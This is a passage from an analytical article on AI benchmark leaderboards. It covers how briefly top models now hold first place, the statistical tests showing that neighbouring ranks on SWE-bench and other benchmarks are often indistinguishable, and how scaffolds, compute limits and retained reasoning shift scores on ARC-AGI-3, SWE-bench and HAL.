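and the median gain in the table of leaders is 1.96. For comparison, METR's time horizons, which double about every 3.6 months, grow by about a third in seven weeks.

A laboratory that is slightly behind can also take first place if it releases at the right time. Say laboratory A releases a model every 70 days, and laboratory B's models always match what A could have released 30 days earlier. If B releases a model 40 days after A, its model is 10 days of progress ahead of A's latest, or about 0.4 points. B then leads for 30 days, until A's next release. If B released only 20 days after A, it would come second. If B were more than 70 days behind, it could never lead.

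On the September scores, only OpenAI and Anthropic were close enough for release timing alone to decide which ranked first. The best model from any other company, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.33. That was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, or about 19 weeks of progress, which is longer than OpenAI or Anthropic usually goes between releases. To take first place, a company that far behind needs a larger jump than the trend alone would produce. Google seems to have made one with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September.

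### How often the companies release models

Epoch AI's release dates show that the gaps between releases have become short. Its data ends before the last of the four Gemini models in this table came out, so that model's timing comes from Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026).

| Series | Releases | Period | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | 7 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 56 days |
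| Anthropic, Opus 4 to Opus 5 | 7 | May 2025 to July 2026 | 71 days |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 4 | May to September 2026 | 35 days |

Anthropic has sped up its releases within this period. The first three gaps between its Opus models averaged 86 days, and the last three averaged 56. Google's gaps fell from 63 days to 23 and then to about 20. OpenAI's have ranged from 28 to 98 days, with no clear trend.

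Frequent releases don't guarantee first place. Gemini 3.5 Flash led APEX-Agents in May, but no Flash model scored by Epoch AI has led Epoch's index, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.3 points lower than its predecessor. In early September, Fortune noted that Gemini 3.8 Flash was only tenth on Artificial Analysis's index. Google still had not released the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June.

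July was the busiest month of the summer for model releases. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) covers the releases of Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 between 8 and 16 July. None of them displaced Fable 5 from first place on the Intelligence Index, but GPT-5.6 cut Fable 5's lead from four points to one.

Opus 5 took first place on that index after its release on 24 July, ending Fable 5's lead after about 45 days. But on Epoch's index, Opus 5 scored 0.9 points less than Fable 5, so Fable 5 kept its lead, which had reached 84 days by September.

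Companies also release several versions of a model, which can shorten leads without a new generation of models. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and all three scored 51 or more on the Intelligence Index. In Epoch's table, o3-pro ended o3's lead by scoring 0.45 points higher, and GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's by scoring 0.29 points higher. In both cases, OpenAI had built a version of the existing model that used more computing power. If these two versions didn't count, o3 would have led for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103, both longer than o1's 98 days in the July study.

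### Why GPT-4 lasted so long

Staggered releases shorten leads only when competitors are close, and in 2023 none were close to GPT-4. Google's PaLM 2-L, released two months after GPT-4, scored 11.5 points lower on Epoch's index. Anthropic's Claude Instant, the best model from another company during GPT-4's year in first place, was 5.1 points behind.

Slow progress also helped GPT-4 stay first. Epoch AI puts the trend for models without reasoning at 6 points a year, so gaining 5.1 points would have taken about ten months. At the current rate of 14 points a year, it would take a little over four months.

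The size of this acceleration depends on how one divides the period. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts progress at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are hard to check, so progress on office work may have sped up less than these estimates suggest.

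GPT-4's long lead also appears on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, so it isn't just a product of Epoch's method. Claude 3 first passed GPT-4 there in March 2024. Willison (2024), in *The king is dead*, wrote that GPT-4 was by then over a year old and that "it took that year for anyone else to catch up".

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that the study could be evidence that GPT-4 was an outlier or that competition has since become fiercer. The scores support both interpretations. GPT-4 had an unusually large head start, and no later model has had a year without rivals. Even o1-mini and o1, which each raised the record by more than six points, stayed first for only about three months.

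### Close rivals or a coarse measure?

Leads could be short because the best models are so close that small improvements change the order. The index may also be too imprecise to measure such small differences, in which case a better model could sometimes lose first place by chance.

There is good evidence that the index is too coarse to confirm single changes of leader. In the September data, GPT-5.5 Pro's 90% interval runs from 158.95 to 164.88, about three points either side of its score. Seven weeks of progress adds only 1.9 points, and adding three takes about 11 weeks, so the typical new leader arrives before the index can clearly separate it from the old one. The intervals may overstate the problem a little, because two models tested on many of the same benchmarks probably share some of the error.

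One way to see how much this matters is to recount the leaders with a stricter rule. Suppose a model has to beat the current leader by at least three points to replace it, which is a rough cut-off and not a test of statistical significance. The September scores then give these results:

| | Any gain counts | Gain of at least 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders after GPT-4 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-4's lead | 352 days | 464 days |
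| Median of later completed leads | 48 days | 84 days |
| Longest later completed lead | 104 days (o1) | 174 days (o3) |
| Leader on 1 September 2026 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |

More than half of the leaders drop off the list, and the typical lead grows from seven weeks to twelve. A small change in the cut-off would change the list, since GPT-5 misses it by only 0.06 points. But no later model leads for nearly as long as GPT-4 did under either rule, so measurement error can't fully explain why leads are short.

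The index is also precise enough to show real progress over several changes of leader. Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, has an interval that starts at 159.33. That is above the top of the interval for GPT-5.2 Pro, which was first in December 2025, four leaders earlier. A reader can be fairly sure that Fable 5 was better than GPT-5.2 Pro, but much less sure that it was better than the leader in April.

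Competition is also close on a second index. In mid-July, Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 60, GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and Kimi K3 at 57, so the top three models came from three different companies. Six companies had a model above 50, up from two in early June. But Kimi K3 was about four months behind on Epoch's index, so it is less clear that Moonshot had caught up than that OpenAI and Anthropic were close.

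Other measures are coarse enough to hide large differences. In October 2025, four models from three companies shared first place for text on LMArena (now Arena), with ratings from 1441 to 1451. A ten-point gap implies that people would prefer the higher-rated model's replies only 51% of the time. One of the four was GPT-4.5, released in February. On Epoch's index, it scores more than 12 points below the leader of October 2025. People may simply have liked its replies, but a leaderboard on which it still tied for first is a poor guide to how long a lead in general ability lasts.

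Companies have held their leads for longer than models have. Eight of the 17 changes in Epoch's September table are from one OpenAI model to another. Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5, OpenAI had the leading model on 668 of 831 days, or 80%. Three equally good laboratories with evenly staggered releases would each have led about a third of the time. OpenAI's frequent releases and Pro versions account for some of the difference, but the company probably also had better models on this broad measure for much of the period.

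Anthropic had a similar run on Artificial Analysis's index, where four of its models took first place between late May and September 2026. A customer who always used the top model on Epoch's index from GPT-4 to Fable 5 would have changed models 17 times but suppliers only nine times.

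## When is a gap between two ranks more than chance?

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, two leading agents typically get different results on about 60. One has to solve about 15 more tasks than the other, a lead of three percentage points, for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Agents in adjacent ranks near the top of the leaderboard typically differ by one task.

Luck can affect a score in three ways. The benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit one agent, an agent may do better on one run than on the next, and one agent may have more memory or fewer computer crashes than another.

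### The choice of tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work its builders could have chosen. If an agent would solve a share p of all such work, its score on N random tasks has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If an agent solves 79.2% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 75.6% to 82.8%. On 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, an agent that scores 50% in a single run has a 95% margin of about 12 points either way.

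These margins overstate the uncertainty in the gap when two agents attempt the same tasks. If the sample contains many easy tasks, both scores rise, and the gap between them may hardly change. A paired test removes this shared effect by comparing the agents task by task. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 pairs of language models and calculated that an unpaired test typically needs 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test to detect the gap between two models.

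For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the standard paired test is McNemar's. Suppose agents A and B attempt 500 tasks and get the same result on 440. Of the other 60, A alone solves 33 and B alone solves 27, so A leads by six tasks, or 1.2 points. If the agents were equally good, each of those 60 tasks would be like a coin toss, and A's lead would vary around zero with a standard deviation of √60, or about 7.7. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the lead would have to be about

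1.96 × √60 ≈ 15.

A's lead of six is far too small, since two equally good agents that differ on 60 tasks would be at least six apart about half the time. The exact version of the test, which counts the possible coin tosses instead of approximating them, is slightly stricter, and A would have to win 39 to 21.

The 440 tasks with the same result don't affect the test. A lead of 15 tasks is convincing if the agents differ on 30 tasks, but not if they differ on 150. The same gap in percentage points can therefore be strong evidence of a real difference for one pair of agents and consistent with chance for another.

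### No clear gaps in the top thirty

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied the exact test to the public SWE-bench leaderboards. It compared 254 submissions from 2023 to 2025 without running any models, because SWE-bench's maintainers publish which tasks each submission solved.

On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents each solved 396 of the 500 tasks, and six more agents were within 14 tasks of them. The top two got different results on only 36 tasks, and each solved 18 of these. All of the top ten agents solved 285 of the 500 tasks, and none of them solved 51 others, so only the remaining 164 can affect their order.

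The test did not separate any of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty. The smallest p-value was 0.545, so two equally good agents would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. Agents up to five places apart were also too close to separate.

Agents further apart were easier to distinguish. The test distinguished 194 of the 435 possible pairs in the top thirty. But with so many comparisons, about 20 pairs could pass by chance even if all the agents were equal. After a correction for this, 41 pairs remained.

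Liu and colleagues repeated the test on three other SWE-bench leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Tasks analysed | Agents compared | Range of scores | Neighbours separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 points | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 points | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 points | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 points | 14 of 23 |

The method can detect differences that are large enough, as it does on the Test leaderboard. Test has more than four times as many tasks as Verified, and its agents range from almost useless to fairly good, so agents in adjacent ranks typically differ by 42 solved tasks. On Verified, the best agents are too similar for 500 tasks to separate them.

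The top agents solve similar numbers of tasks, and mostly the same ones. When Liu and colleagues paired up the 16 best agents, the stronger agent in each pair typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If their successes were unrelated, this figure would be about 77%. Together, the top ten solved 449 tasks, only 53 more than each of the two tied leaders solved alone.

Faulty tasks could explain some of this agreement, since a broken test can fail all ten agents. But software engineers' estimates of how long each repair would take suggest that difficulty matters more. The engineers expected 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved to take less than 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 tasks that none solved. Some of those 51 may still be impossible, given the faulty tests that OpenAI found.

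Huang recalculated the scores of the top ten on Verified with equal weight for each of the benchmark's 12 software projects, because some projects supply many more tasks than others. Huang counted a lead only if it was at least two points and its 95% interval excluded zero.

Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, only five had a lead that met both conditions and did not depend on the weighting. One more pair was sensitive to the weighting, and the other 39 failed at least one condition. When Huang widened the intervals to account for making 45 comparisons at once, every interval included zero.

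The new weighting also moved TRAE, a scaffold running the model Doubao-Seed-Code, from third place to first with 78.0%, while one of the agents that had tied for first fell to 76.8%. Each of these scores has an interval about 15 points wide, so the new order is no more certain than the old one. On tau2-bench, the customer service benchmark, Huang compared four systems and could not determine which was better in any of the six pairs.

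### How much one agent varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score changes from run to run. They tested three open models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified, 60,000 attempts in total.

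The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero, which should make a model pick the most likely word every time. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause small differences at that setting.

A small difference in wording can decide whether an agent solves a task. In two runs on a task from the Django project, the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens, then worded its next step slightly differently. In one run it searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place. In the other it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

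The best of these models solved about 64% of the tasks, and today's leaders are probably more consistent from run to run. Two runs of one agent should, on average, disagree on no more tasks than runs of two different agents do, and neighbours near the top of Verified typically disagree on 61 tasks. The variance of an agent's score, counted in tasks, is half the expected number of disagreements between two of its runs. The leaders' standard deviation should therefore be at most about √(61/2), or 5.5 tasks. This upper limit equals 1.1 points, which is still more than five times the typical gap between neighbours.

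Scores vary more between runs on small benchmarks. If an agent is certain to pass or fail half the tasks and has an even chance of passing each of the others, its score has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points on 500 tasks and 4.4 on 66. Averaging three runs, as Artificial Analysis does for Terminal-Bench 4.0, reduces the latter to 2.5. If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 vary this much, Astra's seven-point lead on that benchmark is about two standard deviations of the difference. That is barely enough to rule out a lucky set of runs, and the calculation leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of tasks.

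Results vary similarly outside coding. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes a task about reimbursing expenses. Over three runs, agents using Opus and Qwen both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best run was a poor guide to the others.

### How the computers affect the score

When an agent writes and runs programs, its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Problems with the computers caused as many as 6% of the tasks to fail.

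The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped an agent's environment as soon as it exceeded this amount, whereas the official leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six different limits. It gave detailed results for three of them:

| Limit | Tasks that failed because of the computers | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
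|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the success rate by almost four more points, although crashes fell by only 1.6 points. With more resources, the agent could use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out.

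Memory limits can affect the order of models as well as their scores. On one statistical task, some models start by installing a large set of standard packages and, under a tight limit, run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and finish the task. Tight limits therefore favour models that use little memory, and raising the limit helps the others.

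The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it didn't measure this formally.

Differences between computers matter mainly when scores come from different operators, as when a laboratory compares its own result with a rival's published one. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the operators have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. Agents now get eight hours for every task, and frontier models rarely run out of time.

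### Why the top score is usually too high

The top-ranked agent is more likely than the others to have been lucky. If eight equally good agents each complete one run, and their scores vary independently, the highest score will on average be 1.42 standard deviations above their shared expected score. The figure is 0.56 for two agents and 2.04 for thirty. With a standard deviation of one point, the top scorer among eight equal agents looks about 1.4 points better than it is, and it would probably score lower on a second run.

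Luck in the choice of tasks also inflates the top score. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated by how much, using the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in February 2026. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, measured how far the top agent's score on each draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark, and scaled the result to the full 500 tasks. By this estimate, the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The excess would be larger if the agents' results were independent, but the agents solve mostly the same tasks, so a lucky draw tends to raise their scores together.

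An excess of 0.9 points is larger than the usual improvement on this leaderboard. In 2025 the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9. Many of the new leaders may have been no better than the agents they replaced, though a series of such records can add up to real progress.

To check their correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and then scored the winner on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it. Shorter benchmarks tend to need larger corrections. On tau2-bench's 50 airline tasks, the correction lowers the leader's score from 69.0% to 65.9%. Halving the amount by which a leader's score is inflated takes about four times as many tasks.

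### Unresolved does not mean equal

Two agents may still differ even if a test fails to separate them. In the example with 33 and 27 wins, the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −9 to +21 tasks, so B could be 1.8 points better than A, or A could be 4.2 points better than B. To show that the agents are equal for practical purposes, a researcher would have to choose a difference too small to matter, such as two points, and find that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero, which it does not in this example.

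A test with this few tasks misses many real differences. Suppose A really wins 60% of the tasks on which the two agents differ. Over 60 such tasks, it will lead by 12 tasks on average, or 2.4 points, but the exact test will detect its advantage only about a quarter of the time. A small lead is still weak evidence in A's favour, so a buyer should prefer A if everything else is equal, but a modest difference in price could easily matter more.

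Even a significant gap may not reappear in a new sample of tasks. Kotawala therefore uses a stricter standard, under which a benchmark must be large enough to detect a gap of the observed size 80% of the time. This requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten fail this standard. Six fail if the calculation accounts for the tendency of questions on the same subject to be easy or hard for the same models.

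### Tiers and rank intervals

One remedy is to publish tiers instead of exact ranks. Liu and colleagues put the top agent in the first tier and add the agents below it until they reach one that is significantly worse than the tier's leader. That agent starts the next tier. Their rule divides the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified as follows:

| Tier | Tasks solved | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
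| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

Tiers create sharp boundaries that the data don't support. The lowest-ranked agent in the first tier solved only four more tasks than the highest-ranked agent in the second. The boundaries also depend on the rule used to separate agents. When Liu and colleagues correct for multiple comparisons, they get two tiers, of 19 and 11 agents. Xu and colleagues use another method and put 13 agents in the top tier, or 29 if they require much more certainty before separating two agents.

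A rank interval avoids these boundaries by giving each model its own range of plausible ranks. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) compares each model with all the others. A model's best plausible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse.

They show this with votes from Arena's chat leaderboard for 45 models, most of them from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly better than every other model, so its only plausible rank was first. OpenAI's o3 came second. Only Gemini was significantly better than o3, and 38 models were significantly worse, so o3's rank could be anywhere from 2 to 7. Llama 4 Maverick, in seventh place, could rank anywhere from 2 to 8. Any of the six models in second to seventh place could therefore be second.

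The method of calculating the intervals matters when models are tied. In simulations with ties, Neuhof and Benjamini found that intervals from ordinary resampling, which draws as many results as the original data contain, included the true ranks 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own intervals. To avoid this problem, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks than the benchmark contains.

Neuhof and Benjamini also calculate a wider interval for predicting a model's rank on a new kind of task. More data narrows the interval for the tasks already tested, but it doesn't necessarily narrow the wider one, because a model's true rank may differ from one kind of task to another.

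Some leaderboards publish margins of error. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% ± 1.8, Claude Fable 5 at 83.8% ± 2.3 and GPT-5.5 at 83.2% ± 2.2. The order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is uncertain because their scores differ by only 0.6 points. Astra leads Fable 5 by 3.6 points. If the errors are independent, the margin of error for that difference is √(1.8² + 2.3²), or 2.9 points. Astra's lead is therefore statistically significant if the published margins are 95% intervals, even though the two models' ranges overlap slightly. Sonnet 4.6's narrow lead on GDPval-AA was less certain.

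### More runs or better tasks

Repeating the runs reduces the luck that comes from an agent's own variation. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs per agent needed to detect a gap of δ is roughly

n = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

for an 80% chance of success at the 5% level. With the median σ of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a five-point gap takes two runs of each agent, a two-point gap takes nine, and a one-point gap takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs mean 18,000 attempts per agent, which few universities could afford. Even then, the result would apply only to those 500 tasks.

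In the example with 33 and 27 wins, the benchmark would need about 3,200 tasks of the same kind for A's lead to become significant, if the agents kept differing at the same rate. Liu and colleagues calculate that separating neighbours at the top of Verified would typically take about 26,000 tasks.

Removing the tasks that every leading agent solves makes the gaps look larger without making them more certain. When Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks that still divide the top twenty, the range of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. They still could not separate any agent from its neighbour in the ranking, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which both agents get the same result.

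New tasks help most when two agents often get different results and one wins clearly more of the tasks where they differ. If two agents differ on 54 of every 500 tasks and one wins 60% of those, about 900 tasks are enough to separate them. Benchmark builders can look for tasks that divide strong agents, but if their selection favours a particular agent, it will bias the ranking.

Terminal-Bench now revises its tasks continuously. For version 4.0, its maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, including two that all the latest models had solved in five out of five attempts. Removing those two makes the benchmark cheaper to run but can't help distinguish the top models, so the maintainers are also looking for harder and more varied tasks.

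## How much of a rank is due to the model, and how much to the software and budget around it?

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the video-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, behind Claude Fable 5.2's 79%. So Fable ranks first if all models must use the standard setup, but can at most tie with Astra if each model's best score counts.

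Other OpenAI models also gained a lot from the adapted setup. The scores for the two newest models come from ARC Prize's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

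OpenAI itself tested GPT-5.6 Sol, on the games that anyone can play. ARC Prize tested the other three on games it keeps private.

### What the model can remember between moves

A model has no record of earlier requests except what the scaffold includes in the current one. This matters a great deal in ARC-AGI-3, where the model makes one move at a time and receives the new screen before choosing the next.

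OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard setup worked in July. Before each move, the model reasoned privately, then wrote down the move and a brief note. The scaffold kept the moves and notes but discarded the reasoning. For example, if the model worked out that a blue tile opens a door only after the player touches a red one, but left this out of its note, it had to work it out again before the next move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest entries, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

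OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning in the record. "Compaction" replaces a long record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high on the public games and produced about a sixth as many tokens. It spent less time reasoning before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

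OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize later reported a similar effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", raised GPT-6 Astra's best score on the private games by 37 points. On games it solved in both setups, Astra used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

### The same rules or each developer's own settings?

ARC Prize defends the standard setup by arguing that it gives every model all the information it needs to solve the games and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to work within that setup. A common setup also makes models from different companies easier to compare.

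The concern is that a scaffold may contain part of the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, presents it as a test of how efficiently an agent adapts to new tasks. A programmer who has studied the games could build the right strategy into the scaffold, and the score would then measure the programmer's intelligence. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-designed scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

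This objection doesn't apply to retained reasoning and compaction, because they contain no hints about the games. According to Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet likewise rejects scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general settings open to every customer, if the results state the settings and the cost.

OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both preserve that reasoning. On this view, a test that discards it measures the model under conditions few customers encounter. OpenAI recommends turning both settings on when comparing models.

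Using the same setup for every model isn't necessarily neutral either. When the scaffold discards a model's reasoning, a model that plans only in that reasoning loses much more than one that writes detailed notes. The Decoder reports that the dispute in July was about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, the same rules affected the two companies' models differently.

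The adapted setup, however, hardly separates strong models any more. GPT-6.2 Sol is within two points of GPT-6.2 Astra there, but more than 15 points behind on the standard setup. Strands Agents says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its general-purpose scaffold, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company ran this test itself, presumably on the public games. If the result holds on private games, a good scaffold would put Opus 5 almost level with Astra.

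ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. The adapted score is more useful for judging what a product can do, and the standard score shows how well a model manages its own notes. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is still unfair. The fair comparison for Astra's 100% would be Fable 5.2's score with Anthropic's own settings for managing long conversations.

Such mixed comparisons have already misled readers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%. That comparison puts the models 92 points apart, while the standard setup puts them 55 points apart, which is still a very large gap.

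### One model in nine coding scaffolds

Scaffolds affect coding scores too. Liu and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified, which found no clear gaps between neighbouring entries in the top thirty, also sorted the entries by model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine scaffolds and solved 168 of the 500 tasks in the worst and 317 in the best. That difference of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the range of scores in the top thirty.

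That is the most extreme case. Among models tested with at least two scaffolds, the typical range is 15.6 points. Changing the model within one scaffold typically gives a range of 12 points, so the two choices seem to matter about equally.

In these entries, the number of points a scaffold adds depends on the model, so an analyst can't recover a ranking of models by subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold. The scaffold epam-ai-run beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but by only 51 with Claude Sonnet 4. In a comparison using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, it beat another scaffold, Agentless, with one model and lost to it with the other, and the gap between the two scaffolds shifted by about 15 points. Liu and colleagues tested nine such shifts, and six remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

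These figures come from entries that teams chose to submit, so they don't prove that the scaffold caused each difference. A skilled team may have written better instructions, spent more on each task or tuned its scaffold to one model. Scaffolds also change under the same name. Three entries that combine epam-ai-run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The figures also leave out more than half the leaderboard, because only 61 of the 134 entries name a single model in a usable form.

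### When the scaffold does the work itself

In the extreme case, the scaffold does so much of the task that the choice of model hardly affects the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case in ComtradeBench, where an agent downloads trade records from an unreliable service. A Kimi model and a Claude model both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

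The scaffold retried failed downloads, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result, all of which the benchmark was supposed to test. The grader checked only the form of the submission, so invented records scored as well as correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues then gave those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that were indistinguishable on the old version now had scores ranging from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two smaller open models. Both repairs were needed, because the old scaffold would still produce the same work for every model, and the models' real mistakes would hardly affect their scores under the old grader.

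In the new version, the model has to copy out the whole cleaned data set, so a zero may mean that it failed at copying rather than that it made bad decisions. Zhang and colleagues also checked tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, which comes with four scaffolds. Switching between them changed a model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1 and changed the order of the models.

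### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy and colleagues measured how unreliable such effects make rankings. They used results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a university project that runs the same models in several scaffolds. The data cover nine benchmarks, 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 task attempts.

Their method splits the variation in results into parts. Some models are better than others in every scaffold and on every kind of task. Other differences appear only with a certain scaffold or a certain task. For a ranking of models, the first kind of difference is the signal and the rest is noise:

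reliability = M / (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variance of the lasting differences between models. T measures how much the models' relative standing changes from task to task, and S measures how much it changes from scaffold to scaffold. R is the remaining variation, t is the number of tasks, and s is the number of scaffolds. A reliability of 1 means the scores reflect only lasting differences, and 0 means they reflect none.

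The formula leaves out how good a scaffold is on average, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. This works only if every model runs in the same scaffolds, which isn't the case on a leaderboard where each company uses its own.

A buyer who will use a model and scaffold together has a different question. For that buyer, it doesn't matter whether a good result comes from the model, the scaffold or the match between them. All three now count as signal:

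reliability = (M + A + S) / (M + A + S + (T + U + R)/t)

A is how much scaffolds differ on average, and U is how much their relative standing changes from task to task. S now counts as part of the signal, so only the choice of tasks and the remaining variation can change the ranking.

Across the nine benchmarks, reliability is higher for complete systems (0.935 to 0.994) than for models (0.148 to 0.841). The square root of reliability is the correlation between the measured scores and the lasting differences. For models, this correlation ranges from 0.38 to 0.92.

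Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds agree on the order of models, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 for the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because Online-Mind2Web has only two scaffolds. None of the nine benchmarks has more than three. Model rankings are clearly less reliable than system rankings, but the reliability estimate for any one benchmark is rough.

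### Why more tasks don't fix it

Suppose M, T and S are all 1 and R is 3.3, the value that R takes in Hardy and colleagues' model. The formula for ranking models then gives:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.78 |

With two scaffolds, increasing the number of tasks from 50 to 500 raises reliability by only 0.02. Adding two more scaffolds while keeping the original 50 tasks raises it by 0.14. More tasks help less because S/s doesn't depend on the number of tasks. If a scaffold happens to suit one model, running more tasks in it only measures the same advantage more precisely. With infinitely many tasks, reliability approaches M/(M + S/s), which is 0.67 for two scaffolds.

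If A and U are also 1, the same numbers give a reliability of 0.97 for complete systems with 50 tasks. The same results can therefore be almost perfectly reliable for choosing a product but only moderately reliable for judging models.

The first row describes a leaderboard with a single standard scaffold. This is fair in that no company can use better software than the others. But the leaderboard can't show whether the top model would still lead in another scaffold, no matter how many tasks it includes.

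In the HAL data, even infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks do help to rank complete systems, so this is consistent with the finding that thousands more would separate neighbouring systems at the top of SWE-bench Verified.

### Why several benchmarks are better than one

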